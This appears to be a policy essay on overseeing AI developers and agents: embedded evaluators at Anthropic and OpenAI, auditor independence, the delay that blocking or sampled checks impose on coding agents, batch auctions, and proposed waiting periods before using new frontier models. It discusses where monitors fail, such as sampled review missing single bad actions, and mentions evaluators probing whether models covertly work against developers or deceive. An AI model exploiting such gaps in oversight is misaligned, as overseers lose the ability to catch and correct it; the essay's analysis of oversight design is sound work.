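In October, Anthropic went further and announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026) points out that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

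On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR considered the figure very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for much of the argument, though they know that evidence is missing.

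The other result came from something closer to a legal audit, a comparison of a company's conduct with its written commitment. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR was able to publish this conclusion even though Anthropic may not have welcomed it.

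Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. But a bank can't send its examiners away, while METR works at Anthropic only because the company allows it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes this objection and adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote, partly answer the charge that METR isn't independent, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

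### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a narrower arrangement with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for two of them, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms for all four.

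| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | Chooses its own priorities within that run |
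| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with public results on released models only |

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part and can request redactions of non-public information. In return, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, including those about the unreleased model. The company's overseers should therefore know more than the public, which will help if they are willing to act.

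The rules about talking to staff may matter most. Assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and also criticised the lack of access to the company's internal messages. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

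These rules would have seriously hindered auditors in a case like Robodebt, where some of the best evidence came from employees with doubts. A worried employee is less likely to approach an auditor who must tell the employer first. OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

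### Who pays, and who can do the work

An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to avoid upsetting that company. The DSA makes platforms pay for their own audits, and Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which auditors become financially or structurally dependent on the platforms. They mention rotating audit firms or creating state-funded auditing bodies. Rotation weakens the commercial tie, but each new firm has to learn a complicated system from scratch.

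Public money isn't enough to make an auditor effective. Australia had a publicly funded ombudsman throughout Robodebt, and the royal commission found serious fault with the ombudsman's office. Britain's Online Safety Act lets a regulator use an outside expert's report to investigate a specific suspected breach by a company, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). This should make it harder for the company to steer the audit towards questions it can easily answer.

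Some evaluators work inside AI companies without a fee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment, though it got free use of the company's models, and Transluce accepts only computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

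Evaluators who take no fee have to find money elsewhere, which may limit how much they can do. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks. That was enough for about 15 interviews and a review of internal data, but not for regular checks on a company whose models change every few months.

Money alone wouldn't quickly produce auditors with the right skills. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess, according to EconoTimes. A lawyer and a programmer can audit a benefits system together if they agree on the test cases. People who can test an advanced AI model are harder to find, because many of them work for AI companies or have friends who do. A strict rule against such ties would make evaluators more independent but would exclude some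 of the few people who know what to look for.

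## How much speed oversight costs

METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic without delaying any of its models' answers. An audit takes staff time, but it slows a system only if somebody has to wait for the auditors before using it. How much oversight slows a system therefore depends mostly on whether the check blocks its use, and how much the delay matters depends on who is waiting for the result.

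### Checks that block and checks that don't

Suppose a coding agent needs 1,000 actions to finish a job, at three seconds each, so the job takes 50 minutes without interruptions. Eight of the actions are irreversible. A person takes ten seconds to judge an action, and a machine checker takes one second.

| Check | Delay while the agent works | What takes effect before anyone checks it |
|---|---|---|
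| Person approves every action | 2 hours 47 minutes | Nothing |
| Machine checker approves every action | 17 minutes | Nothing |
| Person approves only the irreversible actions | 80 seconds | 992 reversible actions |
| Machine checker runs alongside the agent | None | Every action, for about a second |
| Person reads a random 5% of actions afterwards | None | Everything, and a single bad action has a 95% chance of escaping the sample |
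| Person reviews all the finished work | None | Everything, until the review |

A blocking check can delay an agent for much longer than the check itself takes, because the agent also has to wait for a person to respond. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight in auto mode and reviews their finished code in the morning. If one of those agents asked for permission at 11 p.m. and nobody answered until 8 a.m., a ten-second decision would delay its work by nine hours.

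A check that runs alongside the agent works well for mistakes that take a while to do harm. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of AI agent teams back to the first error. Half of these errors occurred within the first 18% of the run, and the median gap before the failure appeared was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. A checker lagging several steps behind could therefore have had time to stop many of these runs. However, an AI model did the tracing, and most of the runs were attempts to answer questions, where a mistake does little harm until the agent gives its answer. A lagging checker would be too late to stop a command that does its harm in one step, such as deleting a database.

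Checking afterwards works only if people can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

### What review costs at work

Among organisations that have adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes, according to Anthropic. If auto mode caused the whole difference, that would show roughly how much manual approval slows work. But the comparison was not randomised, and the most productive programmers may also be the ones who most dislike interruptions and so choose auto mode. In Anthropic's trial, auto mode also caught far more dangerous commands than manual approval did.

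More pull requests also mean more work for reviewers. The reviewer in the earlier queue example, who can handle 30 cases an hour, can keep up when 24 arrive each hour. If arrivals rose by 25%, to 30 an hour, the average wait would keep growing, and the organisation would have moved the delay from programming to review.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how long complete review would take. By August 2026, AI agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. That estimate doesn't include the time needed to check whether the text is right.

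The agents also spend a lot of time waiting for people, though accounts of the study differ on how much. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), says agents spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, says waiting for people accounts for 80% of session delays, which could be much less time. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports that agents wait for people longer than they work, which fits the Korean version better.

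If waiting takes up 80% of a session, removing all of it would make the session five times as fast. But an agent may be waiting for its next task rather than for approval, so much of this time may be unrelated to oversight. Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An employee with four sessions open may lose nothing if three sit idle while she reads the fourth.

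Employees' attention is harder to replace. According to PyTorchKR, managing agents, including building tools to keep track of them, grew from 10% to 22% of work. The same summary reports that engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is mildly reassuring about how much they review, but engineers would not have reversed defects they hadn't found, and they did not adopt agents at random.

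People can spend less time on review by delegating work that is easy to check. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to AI. They tended to give it tasks whose results they could verify quickly. AI models have improved greatly since that survey, so the 20% figure is out of date, but supervision still adds little delay when a task takes an hour to do and a minute to check.

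### Which outputs people need to read

Reviewers can also save time by reading only the outputs most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Answers below a chosen level would go to a clinician, and the rest would go through without review.

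Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5% of cases). To reach 76% reliability, however, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, probably because GPT-5.4's stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers were wrong. In 1,000 cases, that is 96 extra reviews, or 16 hours of work at ten minutes each.

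These percentages rest on an assumption about how often clinicians would get the reviewed cases right, because no clinician actually reviewed them. The overall reliability is:

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

Suppose a system's answers go through without review in 70% of cases, and 75% of those answers are right. If clinicians get 90% of the remaining cases right, overall reliability is 79.5%. If they get only 75% right, perhaps because they defer to the machine's answer, overall reliability drops to 75%, which misses the target. A hospital should therefore measure how often its own reviewers are right before relying on the smaller workload.

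### Races between traders

Share trading is the hardest place to add a check, because a delay too short for anyone to perceive can lose a trade. But the speed may not be worth much to anyone other than the trader. Exchanges usually handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When a futures contract on the S&P 500 rises in Chicago, a fund traded in New York that tracks the same index is briefly too cheap. The trader whose order reaches New York first can buy the fund at the old price from someone who hasn't yet cancelled their offer.

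Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that the median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily on speed, including about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York by three milliseconds, but they were mostly competing for the same profits.

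Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then matches them all at a single price. Traders whose orders arrive in the same interval compete on price, and arriving slightly earlier gains them nothing.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) later measured the races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Because the messages included failed attempts to trade, the researchers could identify the losers as well as the winners. They found about one race a minute in each of the largest companies' shares, typically lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about 20% of trading volume. An average race was worth very little, but the researchers estimated from these data, which are now old, that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading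 by 17%. They extrapolated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide.

Batch auctions would also make safety checks less of a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a broker's software takes 10 millionths of a second to check an order. In a continuous market, that delay is enough to lose a typical race to a rival who skips the check. With an auction every tenth of a second, the delay matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before the auction, which would happen about once in 10,000 times. A tenth of a second is too short for people to think, but it would give software time to enforce limits that people had set.

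An exchange that began matching orders in batches while others traded continuously could lose business if traders preferred continuous markets. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until it switched to continuous trading in 2020.

### Families waiting for money

Speed has a clearer value in a benefits office, where a family may need the money for rent. Even there, a delay hurts some people much more than others. The agency's software approves about 5,400 claims an hour and refuses 600. If reviewers hold a refusal for a day to read the claim, someone who isn't entitled to benefits only gets the answer a day later. Someone wrongly refused may get their money the next day instead of after an appeal. If reviewers hold an approval for a day, the family almost always waits for money it is owed.

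Suppose 480 refusals a day are wrong and an appeal takes 60 days. If reviewers catch half of them within a day, they save those families 14,160 days of waiting, and more if some would never have appealed. Holding each day's approvals as well would add about 43,000 days of waiting. The agency's 20 reviewers have just enough time to spend two minutes on each refusal, so they would fall behind in a busy hour. The agency would therefore do better to pay approved claims at once and have auditors sample them later. Some families would be overpaid, and a later demand for repayment could hurt them badly, so the auditors would need to work quickly.

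Delay harms claimants even less when the agency wants money from them. The person in the Robodebt example faced a false debt of A$3,250. If officials had spent a month checking it against payslips, the government would have lost about A$14 in interest, at 5% a year. Robodebt mostly saved the government the work of checking, which would have been expensive across hundreds of thousands of debts. But a shortage of staff is different from a need for speed, and the government could have sent fewer demands.

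### A two-week wait for new AI models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, the company he runs, would try deliberately slowing some of its work. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors with no human understanding or intervention. He also suggests a waiting period required by law, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could extend.

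The length of the wait determines which checks fit. An 11-week assessment like METR's could finish within 90 days but not within 14. Fourteen days would leave time for automated tests and a short human investigation.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promised 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In his example, self-improving AI needs six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, so six waits would add at most 84 days.

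The actual delay could be much shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate what different waits would do if developers kept to them as AI progress accelerated:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
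|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's separate decision to postpone a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Such a pause slows a developer little, and its value depends on how safety staff use the six weeks they gain to improve security before the next model exists.

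### The cost of slowing alone

A developer that waits while its rivals don't may lose customers and influence, and less careful companies may end up building the most powerful systems. A broker faces the same problem if its safety checks mean that faster rivals always trade first. This objection to waiting doesn't dispute that it would be safer if everybody did it.

Common rules are the usual answer to competitive pressure. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposes that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. If every company has to wait 60 days, none falls behind the others by waiting. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Batch auctions work similarly, because the exchange imposes the same interval on every trader.

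The reply is weaker against rivals the rules don't cover. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowing down, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, along with continued export controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but argues that Anthropic's own pursuit of superintelligence pushes others to race, which makes it harder to slow down alone.

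Companies may also get around a shared rule by competing in ways it doesn't cover. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

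A waiting period has a similar gap if it applies only to major new models, because a company could make many small improvements and use each one immediately. Lifland's estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait generously assumes that it covers every incremental improvement. To enforce that, someone would have to check which models a company's researchers were using, and Amodei expects embedded evaluators to do that kind of checking.
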